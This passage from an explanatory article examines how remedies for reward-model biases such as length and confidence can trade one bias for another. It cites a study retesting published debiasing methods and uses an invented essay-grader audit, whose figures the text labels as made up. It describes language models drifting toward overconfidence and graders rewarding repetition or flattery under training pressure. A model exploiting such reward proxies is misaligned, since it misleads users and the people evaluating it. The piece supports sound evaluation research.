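It is less clear that the shift towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a penalty this large may have damaged the answers in other ways. The experiment also used only one small language model and one reward model.

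### Why a fixed test set can miss it

The effect of a remedy also depends on the language model that developers train with the reward. Suppose that length L and confidence C each have a standard deviation of 1 in its responses, with correlation ρ, and follow a joint bell curve. Let the reward be aL + bC, and let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training then changes average confidence by:

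with length in the reward: (b + ρa) / β

with length removed: b / β

Removing length therefore changes the outcome by −ρa / β. If a and β are both 1, confidence rises by 0.5 when ρ is −0.5 and does not change when ρ is 0. The reward model and the test set can be the same in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting models that produce identical results on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. After training, the same remedy works in one model, works with a side effect in another, shifts the bias in the third and overcorrects in the fourth.

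They also retested two published remedies on five reward models. One was the linear correction by Fein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs. The other estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the second remedy reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to different prompts were pooled. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses, and the same four did so more than before.

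The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of several responses. The chosen responses were better than before for some combinations of reward model and remedy, and worse for others. The linear correction still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Of 30 published works on such remedies, five had a setting in which true quality fell. Another 12 reported better results after training but didn't track enough other cues to rule out substitution, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on quality after training. Lamparth and colleagues propose four rules for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

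1. Use the corrected reward model to train a language model, or to select the best of several responses, and measure the true quality of the results.
2. Measure other cues in those results, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how the correction changes the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but makes training push harder.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

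They acknowledge that passing such a test rules out substitution only among the cues measured.

### Retesting the essay grader

Suppose the history department from the earlier invented audit has its grader retrained to ignore forceful wording. The limits are the same as before: at most 1 point for a harmless edit, and at least 5 for a missing step of the argument. The new results are also invented:

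| Edit | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording, same claims | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| Repeated sentences, within the word limit | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| A compliment to the teacher | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Key step of the argument removed | −7.8 | −4.1 |

The new grader rewards repetition and has become less sensitive to arguments, but the department would approve it if it repeated only the test that the old version had failed. The grader may have become less sensitive to arguments because the strong ones in the training essays were often forcefully worded, so training it to ignore forceful wording also made it respond less to strong arguments.

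A retest therefore has to include both cues that the remedy didn't target and changes that should affect the mark. Some cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words that a response takes from the prompt. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a language model rate quality, with instructions that also forbid giving credit for emoji, a confident tone, flattery and hedging disclaimers.

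The department should retest the grader on essays that were not used in the retraining, because it may have memorised the corrections for the ones that were. Ideally, some should come from a different year or a different group of students. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole response models for the same reason.

Even with new essays, edits can miss a substitution that appears only when writers aim for higher marks. The department can check for this by running the search for high-scoring rewrites, described earlier, with both the old and new graders. If the rewrites that score highest with the new grader are shorter but more overconfident than the old grader's, or contain more errors, the retraining has replaced one problem with another.
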